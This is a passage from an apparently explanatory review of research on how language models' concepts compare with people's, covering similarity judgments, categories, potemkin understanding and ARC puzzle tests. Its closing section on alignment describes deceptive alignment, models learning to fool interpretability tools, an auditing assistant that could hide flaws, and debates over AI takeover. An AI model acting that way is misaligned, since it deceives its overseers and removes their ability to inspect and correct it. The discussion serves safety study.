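*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) supports the view that tuning often gives a model access to representations it already has. In each of seven pairs of models, the base version already had an internal direction for explaining things by analogy, and tuning changed how much the output used it. This is only suggestive, because a style of explanation is different from a concept such as "owl". Overall, tuning clearly makes models' answers about similarity more like people's, but there is much less evidence that it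 does the same for their concepts.

### Categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether over 40 models agree with people on which items belong to a category and which are better examples of it. People class both robins and penguins as birds, for example, but consider a robin the better example. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of their internal representations in each model and compared the groups with human categories, on a scale where chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that processes text but doesn't generate it, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

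The researchers also recorded the scores of one model, OLMo-7B, at 57 points during training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and more slowly after that, with no sign of a confused stage.

The models matched people's judgments poorly on which members of a category are typical. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2 between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of the model's representations of a member and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". This comparison used the input layer, a fixed table of word representations that the rest of the network has not yet processed. Deeper layers did even worse, so the choice of layer doesn't fully explain the poor match. A chatbot might still be able to identify robins as more typical birds than penguins without storing that fact as a distance between words.

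Shani and colleagues' main claim is that models compress meaning more aggressively than people. They score a set of groups by adding two costs. One is the information needed to tell items apart by group. For N items in groups of size n, it is

log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n log₂ n

Specifying which group an animal belongs to takes 0 bits if all eight animals are in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is in its own group. The score, where lower is better, combines this number with the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, which is high when a group contains unlike things. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories in every comparison.

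This result was close to guaranteed, because the method that formed the model's groups is designed to minimize distances between the model's own representations. People didn't form categories such as "furniture" to be compact inside Llama. The models' total compression scores also had no clear relationship with their results on a broad test of knowledge. So the finding that models' internal distances don't capture typicality is more informative than the claim about compression.

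### Features that come from the senses

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that their base model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture to choose the odd one out. This is partly because people saw pictures of the objects while the model read definitions, but text may also be a poor source of knowledge about colour and texture.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered general properties, such as how exciting a flower is; sensory properties, such as how much one experiences it by smell; and movement properties, such as how much one experiences it through actions of the torso. The researchers counted a model as matching people on a property unless they found evidence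 that its ratings agreed with a person's less than two people's ratings agreed with each other.

GPT-4 matched people on all seven general properties, four of the six sensory properties and two of the five movement properties. The combined totals for the other three models were 9 out of 21, 0 out of 18 and 0 out of 15. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual properties, although GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in other ways. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training in their maps, and a small disadvantage after accounting for other factors, but they tested few image-trained models.

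Like a language model, someone blind from birth learns about colour mostly from what others say, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that blind people's knowledge of colour differs markedly from sighted people's. We wouldn't call a blind person's concept of a flower confused. A model's concept may likewise be incomplete and different from a sighted person's, but accurate in what it covers.

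### What matching people would require

People disagree about similarity, so "matching people" could mean agreeing with the majority, resembling one individual or reproducing the range of answers. Suppose 70% of people say a penguin is more like a chicken than a seal. A model that always answers "chicken" agrees with the majority every time and with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 58% of the time. But the model never gives the answer that 30% of people chose.

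How much people disagree depends heavily on the questions. In Linhardt and colleagues' data, where individuals side with the majority 82% of the time, two people should agree on at least 70% of the triplets. Many of those were easy, such as whether a waterwheel is closer in meaning to "watermill" or "fingerlike". Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people harder questions about animals and politicians, and asked each question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. The paper puts agreement between people at 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. These figures are probably some other measure of reliability, because random pairs of people can't agree much less than half the time on a question with two answers. Sorting people by their patterns of answers suggested that even common concepts have at least ten to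 thirty variants. The participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

Tuning seems to bring models closer to the majority's answer but further from the full range of answers people give. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares models' answers with the distribution of human answers, found that instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two answers is a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

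Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used Marti and colleagues' questions to look for variety within a model. They simulated populations by giving the model different personas or making its output more random. In human data, the estimated probability that people hold more than one concept of the same thing is 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models fell short of these figures, and those trained on preferences scored about 8 points lower on average than their counterparts without that training. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and a model given many personas may be a poor substitute for a population.

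The largest study of the question, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), found that tuned models predicted people's behavior less well than their base versions did, across families, sizes and types of tuning. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. The study collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what people actually did. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether a word exists. One participant rejected "seaplane", and a model does well on that response only if it gives some probability to such a mistake.

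This can be true even if tuned models agree with the majority more often. In the penguin example, a base model that gives "chicken" a probability of 70% has an average error of 0.61 on the logarithmic scale that Binz and colleagues used. A tuned model that gives it 99% has an error of 1.39, because it gives only 1% to the answer that the other 30% of people chose. But overconfidence isn't the only cause, because the tuned models' top choices also matched people's less often than before tuning.

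The format of each study may also favour a different kind of model. Studdiford and colleagues asked isolated questions and told the model to reply with one item, which suits a chatbot. Binz and colleagues asked models to continue a long transcript, as base models learn to do, although the result held when they varied the prompt. Their experiments also covered much more than similarity. The effect was largest for language processing and reasoning, where tuning makes models more likely to give correct answers and less likely to give typical human ones.

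Across four generations of Qwen, the gap between tuned and base versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations. The base models became more human-like with each generation, so greater capability alone doesn't explain the gap, though it may resemble the fall at the right-hand end of Olah's curve. Further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in some of the experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

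### GPT-5.4

Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI, to get a rough upper limit on how closely a model's map matches people's. Several weaker open models had more human-like maps. The researchers show GPT-5.4's score as a line on a graph but don't give the number.

GPT-5.4's lower score needn't mean that it has gone beyond human concepts, though it seems to fit what Olah's curve predicts for a model past human level. FastText, a far simpler method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers based on the text around it, also scored notably high. It can't answer questions at all, so a system can produce a fairly human map without being near human level.

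The question is also vague, since "most similar" could refer to kind, use or appearance. Linhardt and colleagues found that when asked whether "cat" is closer to "rat" or "meow", most people chose "meow", but every base model's activations favoured "rat". Both choices are sensible, and GPT-5.4 may likewise have understood the objects as people do but compared them in a different respect, especially since it read their names and the people saw pictures. Its map could also be distorted if its answers were very consistent. When people split 60–40 on one comparison and 95–5 on another, the human map reflects the difference, but a model that always gives the same answer makes both comparisons look equally clear-cut.

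Other tests don't show stronger models becoming less like people. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared how people and models completed 846 analogies. Two halves of the human sample had an average similarity of 0.898. GPT-5-mini was the most similar to people, at 0.825, and Gemma 3 27B, the smallest model reported, was the least similar, at 0.781. Many answers that only models gave received better ratings than people's answers. In the picture version of the odd-one-out task, many closed commercial models also agreed with people more often than any image encoder did.

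The mismatch between GPT-5.4's answers and people's therefore seems more likely to be an artefact of the task than a sign of alien concepts, though one model's score can't rule out either explanation. Researchers could ask GPT-5.4 the same questions again but specify in what respect to compare the objects. If its answers then match people's, its concepts are probably like theirs. If the answers still differ, researchers could test for alien concepts by checking whether the model's groupings predict facts that people's groupings miss, such as which animals can catch the same disease.

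## Whether tuned language models use concepts consistently

A chatbot could arrange birds and tools much as people do and still misuse the word "bird". Researchers test coherence by asking the model to define a concept, recognise examples of it and produce new ones, then checking whether the answers agree. If Olah is right, coherence should be poor in the valley of confused abstractions and good near human level.

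### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with why exams work for people. An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but a few well-chosen ones are enough to reveal a misunderstanding, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and all their haikus will be wrong in the same way.

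The paper treats a way of understanding a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*. A keystone is a minimal set S of items such that, for any f a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who gets the whole keystone right has understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but its f differs from f* somewhere else. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.) An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

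GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third. But when it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

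The classification rate doesn't mean that models got 55% of the examples wrong. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance, and 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the other two rates, so models really did fail 40% of the generating and editing tasks. (The conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper prints 0.44 for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models still average 0.55.)

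The table gives percentages with the doubling removed. The last column comes from a separate test in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its own output was an example.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
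| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

### Models that contradict themselves

A model may misuse a concept because its version of the concept is consistently a bit wrong, or because it has conflicting versions. The self-contradiction test is meant to distinguish these cases. Its scores are twice the rate at which a model contradicts itself. Mancoridis and colleagues give a range of 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest score for a whole model is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. That means o3-mini contradicted itself about 1.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 32% of the time.

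GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed equally often at generating examples, but R1 almost never contradicted itself. R1 may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, or it may have understood them but failed to meet the constraints, which the self-contradiction test didn't include. GPT-4o's behaviour is closer to what Olah meant by confusion. It also doesn't fit the paper's framework very well, because a model that both accepts and rejects the same poem doesn't have a single function f.

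R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That may have helped, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model, scored almost as well.

Reasoning models did no better in a further test. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked its own answers. It also marked answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. On average, about 31% of the marks were not the expected ones, with o3-mini (33%) doing worse than GPT-4o (23%). In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then wrongly marked its own answer as incorrect.

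### People who know a rule and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would combine right and wrong answers the way GPT-4o did with the rhyme. But they didn't test people on their tasks. They judged informally that the tasks weren't too hard for someone who understood the concepts, and gave examples of errors that such a person wouldn't make.

Some of the tasks look hard. One was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An economics student who can define the term might still make a mistake without working it out on paper. Other tasks depend on opinion. Three experts voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and a model was marked wrong if it disagreed with the majority. To interpret the models' errors, we'd need to know how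 often a single expert disagreed with the majority too.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Its guess is that people would still fail less than 20–30% of the time. It also criticises the doubling for making the models look worse. This criticism is fair for classification, but the post's corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, so it shows only half the models' actual failure rates on those tasks.

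People sometimes state a rule correctly and then break it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can explain what makes a number even often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many who get it right still say 798 is "less even" than 400. This is potemkin understanding in people, though the finding doesn't show how common it is.

Their own experiment tested everyday reasoning by giving 142 people short stories with two possible endings. People chose the right ending 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Small changes in wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew on the table. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so most of the errors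 weren't careless.

However, when 99% of people give the "wrong" answer, the question may be flawed. Someone who hears about a stew and a stove will assume the two are connected, since people don't usually mention a stove for no reason. So 71% probably understates how well people reason. It also can't serve directly as a baseline for the potemkin tasks, which were quite different.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on the stories and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Both were more accurate than people, and their errors were less like people's. This fits poorly with a simple reading of Olah's curve, in which coherence and resemblance to people are both high near human level. If people are inconsistent, a model can't match them closely and also be fully coherent.

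Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers fitted people's best. Some of its attention heads responded mainly to relevant changes, such as "north" becoming "south", while others responded to irrelevant ones, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Switching off the second kind made the model's answers much less like people's, but switching off the first kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. The model therefore had a fairly abstract representation of direction, but its human-like answers depended more on the irrelevant details.

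### Judging technical definitions

The seven models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested five newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. For example, they removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, a setting that determines a network's structure and how it trains.

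They expected the models to recognise the true definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to accept many of the false ones. Instead, most models rejected the false definitions but also many true ones. Opus 4.6 had the opposite fault, often noticing a problem with a definition and accepting it anyway. Explicit reasoning didn't reliably help.

A model that rejects nearly every definition will catch nearly every false one, so a high score on false definitions alone shows little understanding. But the bias toward rejection doesn't prove that the models' concepts are confused, because two people with the same knowledge can set different standards for calling a definition correct. The prompt may also have encouraged strictness. As printed, it has a space for the definition but none for the term, and if the models saw only the definition, they couldn't know what it was supposed to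 define.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model may have memorised definitions of sonnets and hyperparameters, so a better test would use rules that it has to work out. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside.

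Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared three models with people on ConceptARC. In the title, performance means the score on a test, and competence means the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when given the grids as numbers, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73.0%.

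The researchers also asked for the rule in words. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. The models could use Python in these runs. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could also have changed the rule's answer.

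A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly described how it did arithmetic. But in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid the model produced matched its stated rule.

The difference between o3 and people is less certain. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. In the extreme case where all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the colour numbers, so the numbers couldn't mislead them.

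When the models received pictures instead of text, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid. A researcher who looked only at the scores would overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in pictures.

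### Ten tests of the same rule

The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator and made 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only open models, so their results don't show what the strongest commercial models can do.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved all ten grids in 23.2% of the puzzles, some but not all in 70%, and none in 6.8%. If its correct answers had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have found the right rule for some puzzles and a partly right one for many others.

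Ten out of ten is a demanding standard, though. A solver who knows the rule but miscopies 5% of grids will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The study includes three pairs of models from the same family:

| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B | 4.0% | 32B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 32.9% | 27B | 63.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 28.1% | 120B | 45.4% |

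In every family, the larger model did better on all 16 concepts, so there is no sign that performance dips as models get larger. But comparing only two sizes can't reveal a fall followed by a recovery. The smaller Qwen3.5 model also did three times as well as the larger Qwen3 model, so size is a poor guide to capability across generations.

Larger models may also do better partly because they are better at answering questions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the linguistic knowledge implicit in a model's probabilities with its answers to direct questions. For the languages with the most resources, the accuracy gap between the two in Gemma 3 base models fell from 0.47 at 1 billion parameters to 0.07 at 27 billion. A small model's answers can therefore make it seem more confused than it is.

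More examples can improve a model's results without making the model larger. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, and with 24 it got 77.4%. The share of puzzles on which it got all ten test grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%. This fits the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun experiments, in which the same kind of network developed clearer features when its training was more varied.

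Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of puzzles were more alike when the puzzles needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than when they shared a ConceptARC concept. Grouping puzzles by operation is sensible, though ConceptARC's designers grouped them by concept. Mondorf and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

### One rule put to five uses

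*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the potemkin test on newer models. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. Each model had to solve the puzzle, write a program for its rule, judge five examples, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

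The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tasks on 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%. The new puzzles may be hard for people too. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it produced the right grid, and didn't run a formal study of people.

Beger and colleagues report that models frequently contradict rules they have written correctly. On the 400 puzzles, when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task, the program agreed with the answer only 21% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes, because a correct program should almost always disagree with a wrong answer.

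In another, more informative experiment, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles that it had passed on all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% of trials when given a single task five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the task had stayed the same. GPT-5.4 also passed 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

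Each task took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time. A model that sometimes gets the rule wrong will seem to contradict its own definition, even if it always follows the rule it has just found. That is a weakness, but a different one from being able to define a rule without being able to use it. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning effort, which limits how long a model works on a problem.

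### Open problems and easy puzzles

Language models' failures on small grids seem hard to reconcile with their solutions to problems that mathematicians couldn't solve. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* covers both a new test on which some newer models did worse than older ones and the solution of Erdős Problem #1196. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve this 60-year-old problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. ChatGPT found the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. Language models have recently solved many other decades-old problems.

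Writing a proof is a demanding test of whether a model uses concepts consistently. If a model defines a primitive set correctly but later puts 3 and 6 in the same one, even though 3 divides 6, the proof fails. A model that finds a correct new proof must have used its concepts consistently throughout a long argument, and it can't have memorised the proof, because the proof didn't exist before. This is strong evidence against the idea that such models only appear to understand mathematics.

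But a model needs to succeed only once to solve an open problem, whereas a consistency test counts every failure. The table shows how much difference this makes if attempts are independent:

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts | Success in all of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 0.6% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

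A model with a 5% chance of finding a proof is very useful to a mathematician who can recognise a correct one, but even a model that is right 95% of the time will fail a ten-part test about two times in five if it must get every part right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of problems in corrected versions of physics benchmarks when given four attempts, but notes that its average score per attempt better measures reliability. Errors in the original benchmarks accounted for 63% of the apparent mistakes that experts checked. Similar errors may explain some of the failures in tests of concepts.

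Time to reason also improves accuracy considerably. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with extensive reasoning. The models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so the extra reasoning must have helped them use what they had already learned, much as a worked example helped PaLM with negation.

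How consistently a model uses a concept also depends on the subject. Mathematical terms have exact definitions, and developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is harder to check whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism. A model could therefore have crisp concepts in number theory and confused ones in psychology.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in how models reason about people's beliefs and offers three possible explanations. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the right information without connecting it to what it does. The book compares this to chess, where someone can know all the rules and still find it hard to play out a few moves in their head. The letter-counting results best fit the second explanation.

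*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models explain procedures and carry them out through separate pathways, with no automatic link between them, and considers this a fundamental limitation. Its main example is GPT-4o, which could explain how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Separate pathways may account for some of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it's hard to see how a model with such a limitation could produce a long, original proof.

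A good explanation is weaker evidence of skill in a model than in a person. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts language models with skilled craftspeople, who can often do things they can't explain. A model will produce a fluent explanation whether or not it reflects how the model works.

Researchers will probably have to change a model's internals to find out whether it has one concept or several. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes altering a model's representations of other players' beliefs during the cooperative card game Hanabi to see whether its moves change. A similar experiment could alter a model's representation of a haiku so that the middle line has eight syllables. The model would be using a single concept if its definition, judgments and poems all changed, but if only the definition changed, its knowledge of what a haiku is would be separate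 from its ability to write one.

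## What a confused stage would mean for alignment

Alignment means making AI pursue what people intend, which depends on a model having some grasp of what they intend. A confused concept of harm or honesty could therefore do a lot of damage, unlike a confused concept of a haiku.

### Goals that form too early

Suppose developers train an AI system to manage a marine reserve and reward it for keeping the fish alive. Early in training, the system recognises fish by their scales and tapering outlines, so it learns to protect animals with those features. Later it learns zoology, including that a seahorse is a fish. If its goal is to protect whatever it currently understands to be fish, the goal improves along with its understanding. But if the goal is tied directly to scales and outlines, the system could know that seahorses are fish and still let them die.

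Further training with rewards could correct the goal, but only through cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. If one animal in 200 is a seahorse and the two goals agree about all the others, the system already gets 99.5% of the possible reward. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change, and none if the people giving the rewards also forget about seahorses.

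Evolution is the usual example of learning that improved a concept but not a goal. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but none of them had a concept of genetic fitness, so they could not want it. People ended up wanting food, sex and children instead. Learning what genetic fitness is did not make it their goal, and they still use contraception, which can reduce it.

Language models learn in a more favourable order. A base model learns many human concepts from text before tuning gives it anything much like a goal, so tuning can use concepts that were not available to evolution. OLMo-7B, for instance, acquired most of its agreement with human categories early in its text training. But those were categories such as birds and furniture, and a concept like honesty may take longer. The timing argument is still less worrying for a chatbot than for a system that learns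 its concepts and goals together, through rewards from the start.

The problem could also return once a model surpasses human-level understanding. If the model replaces its human-like concept of a person with an alien one that predicts better, a goal that relied on the old concept has to carry over to the new one somehow.

People disagree about how much a slightly wrong goal matters. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an extremely capable AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In the comments, he says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he wouldn't count it as survival if the AI then built an optimised imitation of humanity. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's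 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies to Soares that killing everyone would give an AI perhaps a billionth or a trillionth more resources, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain. He still puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at around 50%, mainly because of conflict during or after the takeover.

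Both are discussing an AI that has already taken control. A flawed concept is much less dangerous in a system that accepts correction. If the manager lets the reserve's staff change its goal, they can point out the seahorses. The goal then needs to be good enough for the decisions the manager actually makes, and the staff need to notice when it isn't.

### When inspection would work

Interpretability might reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal before the model does any harm. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah considers this the most important use of interpretability. Developers would check what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard the model and try again.

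Olah's team measured its progress towards this with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example by making it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to find the alteration by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes.

If Olah's curve is right, inspecting a model would be most useful near human level and least useful in the valley of confused abstractions, where goals would also be most likely to attach to bad concepts. Near human level, a bad goal left over from the valley might even be easy to spot, because a rule about scales and outlines would look odd beside a clean concept of fish. But developers would have spent a lot on training by then and might be reluctant to start again. Olah would prefer to audit models throughout development, though that means also inspecting them in the valley, where it would help least.

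The useful period could also be short. Hubinger thinks interpretability would still help a lot if AI improves gradually, since developers would have time to study systems near human level. If a system went from below human level to far above it within a few weeks, developers might have almost no time to do this.

The evidence so far gives developers little reason to count on this period. Image networks became harder to interpret well before they reached human accuracy, and language models haven't obviously become easier to explain fully as they have overtaken people at many tasks. Developers who wait to inspect their models until they reach human level, expecting it to be easier then, could find it harder.

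Hubinger's amplified overseer might extend the useful period, and Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text are an early version of it. But an AI assistant able to understand a very capable model may be nearly as capable itself, and it could have a bad goal of its own. Researchers can partly check for this with the auditing game, by planting flaws they know about and seeing whether the assistant reports them. An assistant could still report the planted flaws and keep quiet about others.

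Developers might also be tempted to reward models during training for looking good under inspection. Olah and his co-authors suggested giving models feedback on how they reach their answers, but warned that a model might learn to fool the tool used to inspect it. Once developers have used a tool this way, they can be less sure of what it shows in a later audit.

### Concepts that are easy to find

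If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a confused stage is less worrying, because models should eventually acquire concepts close to ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what could happen if the hypothesis failed badly. Developers couldn't give an AI human values, and they couldn't rely on it to follow instructions either, because the words wouldn't mean the same thing to the AI as to people. If it wanted to keep humans around, it might replace people with something that fitted its own concept of a human and took fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world.

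This version assumes that human concepts can't be translated into the AI's concepts at all. Wentworth thinks the more realistic danger is that the translation is very long, so training would have to be extremely precise. If each yes-or-no choice halves the number of candidates, a concept that takes 10 choices to specify is one of about 1,000, while one that takes 50 is one of about a million billion. A natural concept should need fewer choices, so there are fewer ways for training to miss it.

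But unintended goals may be natural too. Suppose that raters try to reward a model for true answers, and that they judge correctly 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the reward favours what the raters believe over what is true. A capable model could have clear concepts of both truth and the raters' beliefs, and training would still push it towards the raters' beliefs.

A model that understands its training could also exploit it. If its goal differs from the intended one, it could behave well during training to avoid correction and pursue its own goal later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A model with better concepts is more likely to understand training well enough to do this. But if the intended goal is easy to learn, the model is more likely to have learned it, and then it would have no reason to deceive.

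Which effect is stronger may depend on the order of events. In the worst case, a model acquires a bad goal while its concepts are confused, then comes to understand its training before anyone has corrected the goal. A model that stayed confused about its training for longer would be easier to fix.

### Whether language models have grasped human values

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a forum post by Matthew Barnett, is about whether GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic, since it seems to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. Barnett argues that specifying human values in a form a computer could use once looked like a hard problem in itself, and that GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions suggest it is easier than the researchers thought. He doesn't say that they expected AI to be unable to understand those values.

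Soares doubts that such answers reveal much about the concepts behind them, and wrote in an online exchange that language models don't yet provide much evidence about whether their concepts are "compact or correct". Soares compared the models with monkeys, which have no concept of genetic fitness. A monkey finds mates and feeds its young, so it often behaves as if it wanted to pass on its genes. This behavior comes from many separate urges, which can misfire, as when a mother goes on carrying an infant that has died. A language model might likewise talk sensibly about fairness using a large collection of rough rules.

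A reader replied that concepts are just the meanings of words, so a model that understands human text must understand human concepts. Monkeys lack the concept of genetic fitness because they can't reason abstractly about evolution and know nothing about genes, but a capable language model has neither limitation.

The reply is more convincing about "correct" than about "compact". A model that often used "fair" incorrectly would be bad at predicting what people write, so training should make its usage more accurate. But a long list of rules could produce the same usage as a compact concept, and the two would differ only in cases unlike anything in the training text. Understanding text is also a matter of degree. Models with potemkin understanding, for example, define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

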